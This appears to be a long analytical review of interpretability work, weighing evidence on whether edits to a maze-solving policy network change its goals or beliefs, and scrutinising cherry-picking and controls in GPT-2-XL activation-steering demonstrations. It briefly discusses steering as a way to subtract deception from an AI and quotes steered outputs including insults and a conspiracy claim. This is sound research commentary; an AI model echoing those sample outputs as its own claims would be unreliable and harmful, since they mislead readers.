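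The need for a value as high as 5.5 when editing channel 55 alone probably doesn't count against the belief reading. A clear record of the cheese's position shouldn't have to be nine times stronger than usual, but this edit likely has to outweigh ten other channels that show no cheese at the target. The best value fell to 2.3 when seven channels were edited and 1.0 when eleven were, which is close to the normal 0.6.

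Turner replied that if the edit changes where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is, that is one way of changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place in the maze, and that place moves with the cheese when there is cheese. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so editing it edits the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't look like motivation, and that seeing this will feel strange the first few times.

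None of the experiments can show whether this view or the reader's is right, because Turner's definition includes the belief. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also concerns what such an edit would achieve in a more capable system. The reader argued that an agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a changed belief in ways nobody can foresee. Editing the agent's beliefs about the world would then not be a reliable way to get a general kind of behaviour, such as petting every cat in the environment. The reader thought that other parts of an agent might allow this sort of control, and would reserve the word "values" for those.

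Turner agreed that edits to beliefs would not give control that scales to such agents. He said he was less excited about redirecting an agent in this way than about learning how training produces motivational circuits, and about new methods for interpreting and steering AI that the results might lead to. This is a large concession, given his hope of subtracting deception from an AI. We have no evidence that subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse indifferent to cheese it can detect.

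Grietzer gave a different reason for talking about motivation. Several channels encode the cheese's position, but each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He compared each channel to a perceptual gate for its computation. This claim is easier to test, because if all the channels fed a single map of where the cheese is, editing any of them should have much the same effect. Editing channel 88 has an effect similar to editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

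This gives Grietzer's view some support, but the evidence is thin. The team admitted that they did not know how to use channel 42 reliably or how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. A network could also keep several copies of the same belief and rely on some of them more than others.

A better test might use the network's estimate of how much reward it will receive, which it computes from the same layers it uses to choose actions. If channel 55 represents a belief about the cheese, an artificial signal close to the mouse should raise the estimate as well as attract the mouse. If the channel only contributes to the pursuit of cheese, the estimate might not change. Mini had begun to compare the two outputs, but neither the March post nor the later paper reports this experiment.

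### What predicts the mouse's choice

The case for several goals also rests on statistics about the unedited mouse. If the mouse has a cheese goal and a corner goal, features of the maze might determine which one it follows at the decision square. Turner's team predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese using logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Their first version used four distances and was right in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

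The team was most interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward loses value with every move it takes to reach, so only path length should matter. Cheese just behind a wall can be close in a straight line but many moves away. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance had a separate effect, because shard theory suggests that situations resembling those where training rewarded cheese-seeking should trigger it. The first regression seemed to show this effect.

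A reader warned that the measurements were correlated, which can make regression weights unreliable and even reverse their signs. This was a real problem here, since the straight-line and path distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and both exceed the usual warning level on a standard check for such correlation.

Grietzer carried out a fuller analysis on the 5,239 mazes that remained from a sample of 10,000. He refitted the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and on 200 random subsets of the measurements. The weight on the straight-line distance to the cheese stayed negative throughout, so more distant cheese was always less likely to attract the mouse. One of the original four distances, from the decision square to the corner region, turned out to be unstable, and the team dropped it as an artefact. (Another reader had thought its effect natural, since a distant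 corner should be less attractive for the same reason as distant cheese.)

The three remaining measurements were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the path distance and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues report how well they predict the outcome together and with one left out:

| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
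| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Without the path distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the cheese's distance from the top right | 75.9% |

The straight-line distance may not matter much, even though its sign is stable. Leaving it out lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it didn't lower accuracy. Leaving out the path distance also makes little difference, because each distance can largely stand in for the other. But the team had separate evidence that the path distance matters. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards it. Similar edits for the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed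 results.

The follow-up post therefore called the evidence for a separate straight-line effect weak, and Turner said he would no longer present it as a headline result. The later paper's main text describes the network's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, but its appendix is more cautious. The appendix gives results for thirteen networks, including the main one, with about 550 mazes for each. The weights on the other two measurements are negative in all thirteen, but the weight on the straight-line distance is negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The effect may be real in the main network, but the team did not establish that it is.

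Even a real effect would not show that the mouse's goals are triggered by what it sees. The network has to estimate path lengths from an image and may do so inaccurately. A mouse that cared only about short paths, but tended to underestimate the length of the path to cheese that looks near, would produce the same statistics.

The strongest predictor was the cheese's distance from the top-right square. This surprised one reader, who expected a convolutional layer to respond to cheese the same way wherever it was. Monte M, replying for the team, posted heatmaps of how often the mouse found the cheese at each offset from the corner. The mouse always found it in the 5 × 5 region used in training, and did worse as the cheese got further away. Monte M cautioned that the relationship was not linear and that the heatmaps were not direct evidence of causation.

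Mini and colleagues concluded from these statistics that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. The follow-up post had described a simpler possible explanation. In this model, the mouse receives some value on every turn for being near the top right, receives a fixed extra amount for sharing a square with the cheese, and discounts the future. It also doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. This mouse would have fixed preferences and one false belief, but might still behave much like the real one. The team doubted that the model would fit the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

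A reader of that post suspected that the apparent mixture of goals came from the narrow training, and predicted that slightly more varied cheese positions would produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner thought many such slight changes would not be enough. He pointed out that even the network trained on the 15 × 15 region sometimes goes to the top-right corner, although its cheese could appear almost anywhere in many of the training mazes. But he thought that scattering the cheese around the maze during training might come closer to producing a general cheese-seeker.

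### Later work on this network and a similar one

An independent researcher looked for the source of the mouse's mistakes in the same network's last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the final action than the cheese channels are. The researcher compared activations in two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed a great deal between them. Its activations summed to about 35 when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese, and to about 10 or less when it should go another way.

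The researcher then selected large mazes where the mouse was on the decision square and the channel's total was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to it almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes, but this usually took it towards the corner and away from the cheese. Channel 73 behaved almost the same way for moves to the right. So by this layer, some of the network's signals are close to instructions to move, and in unfamiliar mazes they often direct the mouse along the path to the corner.

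To check that channel 121 causes the upward moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. Going up seldom helps in such mazes, so the gain shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not that the network would generally do better without it. Setting sixteen important channels to zero in one of the original pair of mazes changed the policy greatly, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, because the information is spread over many channels here too.

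In this work, the researcher hypothesized that some components respond to the path to the cheese, others to the path to the corner, and that the final layers add up their contributions to each action. This describes the mouse's failure without deciding what the mouse wants. The researcher did not explain why some components respond to the corner.

The maze has only one object worth reaching, so it is hard to separate the mouse's goal from its belief about where that object is. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends the work to Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The thesis used a newly trained network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen.

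This network used the same channels for all the targets, and the strength of the activations varied with the target. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, with all the objects still in place.

This looks more like a change of goal than anything in the maze experiments, since the agent went after a different object while the objects stayed where they were. But *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* offers an explanation that makes it unclear again whether the edit changed a goal or a belief. Activations in this network start out strongly negative and rise as the agent collects each key, so adding a constant may imitate a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green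 one. If so, the edit changes something like the agent's belief about its progress, which in turn changes its target.

In the thesis, setting activations to zero in one region also made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was there. The activations seem to mark places still worth visiting, which is partly information about the maze and partly a guide to action. Such a network may not separate beliefs from goals clearly enough for an edit to count as changing one rather than the other.

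Most single-channel edits in Heist needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* cautions that such edits may exploit structure in the weights without reproducing how the network normally selects a target. The same caution applies to setting an activation to 5.5 in a channel where real cheese produces 0.6. The swaps between mazes use values from ordinary runs, so they are better evidence of what the cheese channels normally do.

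## The selected GPT-2-XL completions and how they were chosen

The maze team could draw the mouse's whole policy in one diagram because the mouse has only five actions on each square. GPT-2-XL can continue a prompt in too many ways to diagram, so the May post mostly shows samples, with an ordinary completion on the left and a steered one on the right. Such a pair is weaker evidence if the team had many others to choose from.

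### The ten demonstrations

The post opens with the prompt "I hate you because". The ordinary model calls the other person "the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the model steered with the "Love" vector continues with "you are so beautiful". The first of ten numbered demonstrations further down uses the same prompt but shows different completions: the ordinary model writes "a coward" and the steered one "a wonderful person". The team picked the opening pair from a much larger number of outputs.

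The team listed all ten demonstrations as additions that work well:

| Steering vector | Layer | Coefficient | Prompt | Steered completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" | "a wonderful person" |
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | "I want to kill you because" | "such a great actor" |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" − space | 23 | 1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | "a secret CIA prison" |
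| "Want to die" − "Want to stay alive" | 10 | 3 | A speaker who never wants to die | Death is "a part of life" |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "I think you're" | Three insults |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | Where people go to see the tower | The Vatican; Florence; the French Quarter |
| "Dragons live in Berkeley" − "People live in Berkeley" | 15 | 4 | Why the speaker moved to Berkeley | "a large dragon collection" |
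| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" − "I talk about people getting hurt" | 15 | 4 | A rock flies towards a child | The rock "was never talked about" |
| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | "I went up to my friend and said" | Weddings, three times out of three |
| "Intent to convert you to Christianity" − "Intent to hurt you" | 6 | 3 | A threat to kill someone | "such a good idea", then religious conversion |

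The weddings vector gives the most consistent result. None of the three unsteered completions mentions a wedding, but all three steered ones do. One speaker discusses an episode of a show called Wedding Season, another insists they are not a wedding planner, and a third plans to write about weddings "a lot".

The anger vector also affects all three of its completions, which each start with an insult, but the anger doesn't always last. One speaker goes on to apologise and hopes everyone can be friends again, and another insult leads into a sober news report about patients' satisfaction with surgery. Two of the ordinary completions are already mildly critical, telling someone they are too harsh or out of touch. The vector clearly changes the first few words, but its effect on the rest of the text is less certain.

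The Eiffel Tower vector is weaker than its place on the list suggests. All three ordinary completions put the tower in Paris. The vector removed Paris from all three steered completions, but none of them plainly places the tower in Rome. In the first, visitors go to the Vatican, and the text goes on to describe Rome. The second puts the tower in Florence but continues as if Florence were Rome, and the third puts it in the French Quarter of New Orleans.

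The team also took this example as evidence that steering does more than insert words for the model to copy. The prompt has "eiffel tower" in lower case, while the steered model wrote "Eiffel Tower", which consists of different tokens. But one of the ordinary completions also capitalises the name several times, so the capitals are weak evidence of what the vector does.

### Repeating the words or following them

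With the vector about people getting hurt, the model used words from the steering text without following their meaning, a problem that the successful examples can hide. The vector's contrast pair describes a speaker who avoids a subject, so a successful edit should lead the story away from the child's injury. In the ordinary completion, the rock hits the child in the head. In the steered completion, the rock "was never talked about", which makes little sense, and the narrator then describes causing relatives pain and says that they are "still hurting".

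This distinction doesn't matter for the weddings vector, because a model that merely repeats the vector's words still produces text about weddings, as intended. The steered model even reproduced the phrase "talk about weddings". That surprised the team, because they had recorded and added the vector only at layer 20, where they expected little information about individual words to remain. The dragon vector similarly put dragons in the text, but as items in a collection rather than residents of Berkeley.

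Other demonstrations are harder to explain as repetition. "A great actor" is praise without the word "praise", and "a wonderful person" is affectionate without the word "love". The best example is the conspiracy vector, whose steering text concerns Bush and 9/11. The steered completion about Obama mentions neither, but it reflects the same way of thinking about politics by making Obama "the reason" that ISIS survives. The effect then fades, and the completion becomes an ordinary account of Hillary Clinton's campaign.

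In two of the remaining demonstrations, steering changes the topic or tone more than the speaker's intention. In the "Want to die" completion, the speaker accepts death as inevitable but expresses no wish to die, and the text soon contradicts itself by advising the dying to accept their fate as immortal beings. The evangelist vector produces a muddled comparison between converting to Christianity and converting to Islam, but the speaker doesn't try to convert anyone.

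### Where the edits land in the prompt

The post's alignment tables, which match each token of the steering text to a token of the prompt, help explain some of the reversals. "Intent to praise" and "Intent to hurt" begin with the same tokens, so the activations for "Intent to" are identical in both runs and cancel, leaving only the difference between "praise" and "hurt" at a single position. In the prompt "I want to kill you because", that position holds the word "kill".

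The edit adds fifteen times this difference to the residual stream at "kill". After layer 6, the activations at that position may represent killing only weakly and praise strongly. If so, "you're such a great actor" is roughly the continuation one would expect after "I want to praise you because". This explanation can't be complete, since the layers before the edit have already passed some information about "kill" to later positions. Another possibility is that the vector overcomes a hostile intention that the model still represents. The same two explanations are possible for the "Love" vector, because half of it is added at the word "hate". Prompts in which the hostile word comes after the edited positions would help distinguish between them.

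The two sentences used for the Eiffel Tower vector differ only in their last word, so the activations for the earlier words also cancel. This leaves ten times the difference between the activations for "Rome" and "France", each read in the context of a sentence about the tower. The difference is added at the comma after "eiffel tower" in the prompt.

In the pair about people getting hurt, the extra word "NEVER" near the start of one text shifts every later word one position out of line with the other text. The edit therefore subtracts "talk" where it adds "NEVER", subtracts "about" where it adds "talk", and so on, until it adds "hurt" at the word "child". This misalignment may be why the result looks more like scrambled words than like avoidance. Such word-by-word readings have limits, though, because the weddings vector works best of all and is just as badly aligned, adding "weddings" at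 one position and subtracting it two positions later.

The conspiracy vector covers every token of "Barack Obama was born in", including the last, where edits tend to break the syntax. The selected completion is grammatical, but if many other completions of this prompt weren't, choosing among several outputs would have made more difference here than in the other examples.

### The selection rule

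The team explained its cherry-picking policy in the post's first footnote. For every example after the introduction, they generated three outputs and showed the one that best made the point (best-of-3). They used best-of-30 for the opening example. They chose the "Love" vector for the opening because it gives "especially juicy results", and they wanted a striking change of sentiment without jarring profanity. They wrote that best-of-3 would have been enough there too if they had allowed profanity.

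That explanation is plausible because the first numbered demonstration, a best-of-3 result with the same prompt, is nearly as striking and contains no profanity. That result suggests that good outputs from the "Love" vector were not extremely rare, although one pair is not enough to tell how common they were.

All results used the random seed 0 and fixed sampling settings. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and the seed determines the sequence of random numbers. Fixing the seed stops the experimenters from trying different seeds until they get a good text, and it lets other people reproduce the results. It doesn't remove the effect of selection, because experimenters can still pick the best of thirty outputs generated from one seed.

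The team published a notebook that reproduces the demonstrations, so readers could see the outputs the post leaves out. They said they selected completions to keep the post short, and that the technique is "slightly less impressive" than the examples suggest.

It is unclear from the policy how best-of-3 applies to the anger, Eiffel Tower and weddings vectors, since the post shows three steered completions for each. The team may have generated three and shown all of them. That would fit the inclusion of the completions with the French Quarter and the report on surgery, which someone choosing the most convincing outputs would probably have left out. If so, these three demonstrations involve no selection among completions and deserve more weight than the other seven.

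Even then, three completions are very few. If a vector succeeds with probability *p* each time, it succeeds all three times with probability *p*³. At *p* = 0.37 this is about 5%, so by the usual 5% threshold, three successes out of three are just compatible with a vector that fails more often than it works.

### How selection changes the odds

Suppose that a share *p* of a vector's outputs is striking and that the outputs are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* outputs is striking is

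1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The following figures are illustrations, not measurements of any of the ten vectors:

| Share of outputs that are striking | Chance of at least one in 3 | Chance of at least one in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10% | 27% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A striking best-of-3 example is some evidence of how well the vector works, because it is about three times as likely to turn up if half of the outputs are striking as it is if a tenth are. A striking best-of-30 example hardly helps to distinguish these cases, because it is almost certain to turn up in both. The opening example therefore shows that the steered model can produce such a text, but not that it usually does.

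The same arithmetic applies to the ordinary model. GPT-2-XL might sometimes continue "I hate you because" affectionately without steering, for instance in a joke about someone who is annoyingly perfect. If 2% of its completions were like that, someone who searched thirty would find at least one 45% of the time. A fair comparison would require an equally hard search for the most loving text in both columns. The team doesn't explain in the footnote how they chose the ordinary completion, but they wanted a striking *shift* of sentiment, which depends on both texts, so they may have chosen the pair together.

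Elsewhere the unsteered completions look less tailored. The same continuation of "I think you're" appears in the anger demonstration and in a control experiment with a random vector, and one unsteered continuation of the weddings prompt also appears twice. This repetition would be expected if the team used whatever the fixed seed produced.

Selection is also a weaker explanation for text that the model would rarely write without steering. Unsteered GPT-2-XL would hardly ever write that Obama was born in a secret CIA prison, so picking the best of three unsteered completions would almost never find such a claim. The vector must have made such text much more likely, even if it remained uncommon. An insult after "I think you're" is much less surprising, so it would take a larger sample to show convincingly that steering made insults more likely.

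### Choices that the number of outputs does not count

Picking the best of three completions was only the last stage of selection. Someone first had to choose the contrast pair, the prompt, the injection layer and the coefficient. Turner found many of the vectors, and Udell generated and tabulated the completions. They worked by hand, and the post gives no count of the combinations they tried.

Such a search would have had many settings to try. The ten demonstrations use six different injection layers, out of 48, and coefficients from 1 to 15. The team had noticed that they tended to use later layers for more "conceptual" edits, but they formed this habit while experimenting and had not set it as a rule in advance.

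Suppose, for example, that every vector someone might try produces a striking output only 10% of the time. With best-of-3, each vector has a 27% chance of looking successful. If ten vectors had been fixed in advance, the chance of all ten looking successful would be about two in a million, so ten successes would be strong evidence that the true rate was much higher. But someone who tried forty vectors would expect about eleven to look successful, and could report ten of those. The post would look the same in both cases, and both would count as best-of-3.

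The choice of wording seems to have mattered. In another footnote, the team reported that several slight variations on the Eiffel Tower prompt "didn't work nearly as well", for reasons they didn't understand. They also found that writing both words of the anger pair in lower case, with a space before "anger", removed most of the effect at the same layer and coefficient. Someone new to the method would therefore probably have had a lower success rate than the catalogue suggests.

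On the other hand, the team says it spent only a few minutes finding each vector. A manual search that short could cover several candidates but not thousands, so the demonstrations are unlikely to be rare accidents found in an enormous search. The team could still have tried forty candidates, as in the example.

The team also reported validating the demonstrations on settings they had not used to develop them, and they thanked Grietzer for checking the hyperparameters independently. That is the right kind of check for this sort of selection, but the post gives no success rates from it. The post also omits the results of the team's blinded human ratings, which would have been more informative than most of the catalogue. The raters presumably did not know which texts were steered. According to a footnote, the ratings agreed with the team's other evidence, and the team left them out for simplicity.

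An experiment on where to add the vector does avoid selection among completions. The team used " wedding" minus a space, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 1, on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 100 completions for each of three positions and counted nine words, including "wedding", "marry", "bride" and "honeymoon":

| Position of the edit in the prompt | Average number of wedding words per completion |
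|---|---|
| Front | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.81 |
| End | 0.87 |

With the edit at the front, the 100 completions contained 70 wedding words in total. At least 30 completions therefore contained none, and probably more, since a text about a wedding tends to use such words more than once. This was despite a prompt chosen because it gives the model an opening to bring up weddings. The vector was weaker than the one in the catalogue, so the figure doesn't contradict the three successes out of three. The team did not publish a count for the unsteered model alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the average was due to the vector.

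### The goose instruction and other failures

The team also published edits that they had thought might work but didn't. In the most informative one, they tried to give the model a conditional instruction. They subtracted the activations for "I can say goose" from those for "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase aaaahhhh", and added the difference before layer 10 with a coefficient of 7. The prompt was about the birds in New York City's parks, "especially geese".

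The unsteered model continued with facts about geese and Dutch settlers. The steered model produced broken text about dying, with "heeee-oh" as perhaps the only trace of the special phrase. The team concluded that they could make the model mention some of a steering vector's content whatever the prompt, but could not yet give it conditional instructions.

Conditional instructions are harder targets. An edit can make talk of weddings more likely everywhere just by pushing the model in one constant direction, but to follow the goose rule, the model would have to store the rule, detect the trigger, and only then produce the phrase. In the later paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe a steering vector as "implicitly specified through natural language". The goose example, like the one about people getting hurt, suggests that the wording specifies a topic or mood much more reliably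 than a rule.

However, the experiment was a flawed test of conditional instructions. With a coefficient of 7, the edit damaged the model's language so badly that it couldn't have followed any instruction. The prompt also contained "geese", while the rule was about the word "goose", so the rule, read literally, did not apply. A weaker edit with the exact trigger word might still have failed.

The other published failures include an unpaired "Love" vector, an hour-long unsuccessful search for a vector that would make the model speak French, and a weddings vector that broke the model at a coefficient of 100. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector and the " wedding" minus space vector together worked "sometimes". The team claimed that this produced more loving text on the "I hate you because" prompt and more weddings on the other prompt, but did not claim both effects in one completion.

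Reporting these failures makes the catalogue more credible and more useful. Readers learn that a sensible-looking contrast pair may not work, and that an hour of searching may not find one that does. But the total number of attempts is still unknown. The team picked the failures, like the successes, as interesting examples, so dividing the ten successes by the number of published attempts would not give the method's success rate.

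### Who raised the problem of selection

The team warned in the summary of the demonstrations that this kind of evidence is "vulnerable to selection effects". Before presenting their probability measurements, they recalled the thrill of reading steered completions in which Obama was born in a barn, in 200 BC or in a CIA safehouse. They wrote that such reading can mislead because of small samples and availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader who remembers both the safehouse and 200 BC as successes will overrate the vector, because the safehouse suggests a conspiracy but the date is merely absurd.

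No commenter on the post argued at length that the team had cherry-picked its results, and the longest dispute was about earlier research. One reader saw the report of the French failure as a sign of good faith, because people who wanted to "show off, but not really explain" would not have bothered to include it. Another asked for a write-up of the other ways of editing activations that the team had tried and why it had settled on this one, which came closer to the problem of uncounted choices.

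When Turner later announced the paper that grew out of the post, he wrote that the team had become more confident that the method affects wedding-related sentences while leaving the model's other capabilities intact. By then they had added systematic tests, which, unlike a longer list of chosen completions, can support claims about typical behaviour.

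## Control experiments on the GPT-2-XL vectors

A striking completion doesn't reveal why an edit worked. Perhaps any disturbance of the same size would do, or perhaps the vector just slips an extra word into the prompt. The May post follows its demonstrations with tests of such explanations. Some use the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20, others a wedding vector at layer 6. The amount of data behind them varies a great deal:

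| Question | Test | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Do some vectors fail because they are too small? | Compare their size with normal activations | Exact measurements on one prompt |
| Would any disturbance of the same size work? | Add random numbers | Reading completions; probabilities on dozens of prompts |
| Does the edit just insert extra tokens? | Add activations from earlier layers at layer 20 | Reading completions |
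| Does the place in the prompt matter? | Move the vector along the prompt | Word counts in 100 completions per position |
| Does steering need the whole vector? | Add only some of its numbers | Word counts in 100 completions per setting |
| Do very large coefficients break the model? | Use coefficients of 100 and 2,000 | One published completion each |

### The size of the vectors

For the prompt "I think you're", the team divided the length of the anger vector at each position (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of the prompt's residual stream there. The edit changes two positions, those of "I" and "think", because the tokenizer splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er" and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m". With a coefficient of 1, the vector was about as large as the activations it was added to. The ratio was mostly between 0.7 and 1.3 at "I" and between 0.6 and 1.15 at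 "think", depending on the layer.

The demonstration used a coefficient of 10, which makes the added vector roughly ten times as large as the original activations. The team estimated that the vector then makes up about 10/11 of the stream at the edited positions. A slightly better estimate treats the vector and the original activations as perpendicular, since unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions nearly are. Their sum is then √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 times as long as the original activations. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so the original activations keep only about a tenth of their former strength.

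The team was surprised that the model still wrote coherent text. It may have done so partly because the edit doesn't change the last two tokens, "you" and "'re". By layer 20, these positions already contain information from "I" and "think", and the model predicts the next word from the last position.

Writing the pair in lower case, as " anger" minus "calm", removes most of the effect. The team wondered whether this vector was simply shorter, but it isn't much shorter. The ratio of its size to that of the normal activations starts above 1, peaks near 1.4 and falls to about 0.3 in the late layers. Even at 0.3, a coefficient of 10 would make the edit three times as large as the normal activations, so low size doesn't explain the failure. Nobody offered a better explanation, but the lower-case words also split into tokens differently, so the edit may line up differently with the prompt.

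### Random vectors of the same size

To test whether the anger vector made GPT-2-XL abusive just by disturbing its activations, the team added a random vector instead. They drew its entries from a normal distribution and scaled it to the length of the anger vector at each position, with a coefficient of 1. The unmodified model continued "I think you're" with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there." With the random vector, it wrote "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work." The team saw no qualitative difference between the two sets of completions.

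The fairer comparison is at ten times that size, because the anger vector was demonstrated at a coefficient of 10. There the random vector did visibly change the text. For example, the model began to refer to Shrek with female pronouns, though its writing stayed about as coherent as before. The team doesn't mention any increase in anger, and an increase as large as the anger vector's would have been hard to miss. But they described these completions without counting the insults in them.

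Random vectors may have so little effect because their component along any given direction is typically only 1/√1600, or one fortieth, of their length. Even a random vector ten times as long as the residual stream has a component of only about a quarter of the stream's length along any one direction. It mostly obscures the information at two positions without pushing the model towards a particular topic or mood. The model may therefore tolerate noise partly because the team edited so few positions.

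The team also compared next-token probabilities on dozens of prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If *P* is the ordinary model's distribution over tokens *t* and *Q* is the edited model's, then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) × log [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)]

The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. On most prompts, the anger vector changed the probabilities less than the random vector did. The team took this as a sign that the anger vector has more targeted effects.

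This result is evidence against the idea that the anger vector works by damaging the model, since the vector changes the predictions less than noise of the same size. It is weaker evidence that the effect is targeted, because a vector that did nothing would have the lowest divergence. To show targeting, we would also need to know which tokens became more likely. The post doesn't give the coefficient used for this comparison. If it was 1, the result may not hold at 10, the coefficient used to demonstrate the steering.

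A vector made from random text affects the model differently from a vector of random numbers. The team took the activations for "fdsajl; fs", subtracted those for spaces, and rescaled the result to the size of the anger vector. This produced "strange results", and with a coefficient of 1,000 the model wrote nonsense that looked like keyboard mashing. So the model responds to the content of the steering text even when it is gibberish.

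### Whether the edit just inserts extra tokens

A simpler explanation of steering is that adding a wedding vector at the start of "I love you because" has roughly the same effect as changing the prompt to " wedding love you because". The team objected that a token is either in a prompt or not, so a prompt cannot contain three copies of " wedding" minus three copies of a space, all added to the word "I". The vector's effect might still come from the words themselves rather than from anything the model computes from them.

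The residual stream makes this a real possibility, because at layer 20 it still includes the token's embedding. The anger vector therefore contains the difference between the embeddings of its two words, plus whatever layers 0 to 19 have added. To separate the two, the team recorded activations at several depths and added each set before layer 20, on the prompt "I think you're a":

| Source of the activations | Effect when added before layer 20 |
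|---|---|
| Embeddings (before layer 0) | No noticeable increase in anger |
| Before layer 2 | Some completions insult the other person, others call them nice |
| Before layer 2, enlarged about 2.9 times | Angrier, but weaker than the usual vector |
| Before layer 20 (the usual vector) | Clear insults |

Enlarging the layer-2 vector, as in the third row, makes it about as long as the layer-20 vector. It still worked less well, so the team concluded that layers 2 to 19 not only amplify the vector but also add something that makes the completions angrier. A result in a footnote supports this conclusion. When the prompt ended one word earlier, at "I think you're", the usual vector still worked, but neither the embeddings nor the layer-2 vector had much effect.

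The embedding result is less informative than it looks. Activations grow sharply between layers 0 and 2, so the embedding vector was much too short for a fair comparison, and the team reports no test with it scaled up to full size. The choice of words also made failure likely. "Anger" is two tokens, and the first, "Ang", could just as well begin "Angela" or "Angola". The tokens' separate embeddings don't represent the whole word, and the model can only form that representation after an attention layer combines them. That may be why the layer-2 vector did better. An embedding test with a single-token word such as " weddings" would have been a fairer test of the rival explanation.

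The transplants also leave open the explanation they were meant to rule out, that the edit acts like an extra word in the prompt. A word in a real prompt passes through all the layers, whereas the transplanted embeddings skipped the first twenty. If the edit makes the model behave as though it had read the word "Anger", we would expect activations from layer 20 to work best, because the model computes those when it reads the word. The transplants therefore show only that the processing in the first twenty layers matters. The team addressed the extra-word explanation with a separate comparison between steering and prompting.

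### Moving the vector along the prompt

In the position test, the average number of wedding words rose from 0.70 when the vector was added at the front of the prompt to 0.87 when it was added at the end, with the middle in between. The team concluded that adding the vector later has a stronger effect, but said they wanted to repeat the test with other prompts and more completions. A reader also asked whether the pattern held for other prompts.

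The caution was justified, because the order of the three averages could easily be due to chance. If wedding words occurred independently, the difference of 0.17 between front and end would have a standard error of about 0.13. They tend to cluster, so the true uncertainty is larger. The later paper on the method nevertheless makes the same claim about position.

Adding the vector at the end of the prompt did clearer damage. Many of those completions had broken grammar where the new text began, whereas completions from the front and middle positions were coherent. To see why, the team looked at the five most likely tokens after "I went up to my friend and said". Without the vector, the model favoured quotation marks, a colon and "I". With the vector added to the last positions, this time with a coefficient of 4, the top five were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer", none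 of which makes sense after "said".

One reader, quoted in the post, noticed that all five make sense after "wedding". They are "direct continuations", as in *wedding party* or *wedding photographer*, and not just words on the same topic. The team's own explanation, that the model has no time left to recover, seems doubtful if "time" means layers, since the edit came before layer 6 and 42 layers remained. The reader's observation suggests that the model processed the edited position properly, but as though it held the word "wedding" instead of "said".

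The extra-token explanation describes this case quite well. This doesn't contradict the transplant results, which used a different vector at a much later layer. An early edit with a single word may act much like a replaced token at the position where it is added, even if its effect on the rest of the text is less simple.

### Adding only part of the vector

Turner wondered whether a vector would still work if he added only some of its 1,600 numbers at each position. He put a 75% chance on it failing, because he reasoned that removing half of them should greatly change the vector's direction. The experiment was easy to run, so the team tried it anyway. They added the first *n*% of the dimensions of the " wedding" minus space vector before layer 6, with a coefficient of 4. They then counted wedding words in 100 completions for each fraction and each of six prompts.

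The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as the steering vector included more dimensions. On five of the prompts, wedding words did not appear until at least 60% of the dimensions were included, and their number then generally increased. On "I went up to my friend and said", the count peaked at 70%, so the first 1,120 dimensions produced more wedding words than all 1,600. A randomly chosen completion at 70% was coherent, with the speaker announcing "I'm gonna get married."

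A reader who works with high-dimensional geometry explained why a shortened vector should work at all. Unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so a vector can change a good deal and still be much nearer to its original than to anything else. For a vector whose size is spread evenly over its dimensions, the angle *θ* between the original and a version that keeps a fraction *f* of them is given by

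cos *θ* = √*f*

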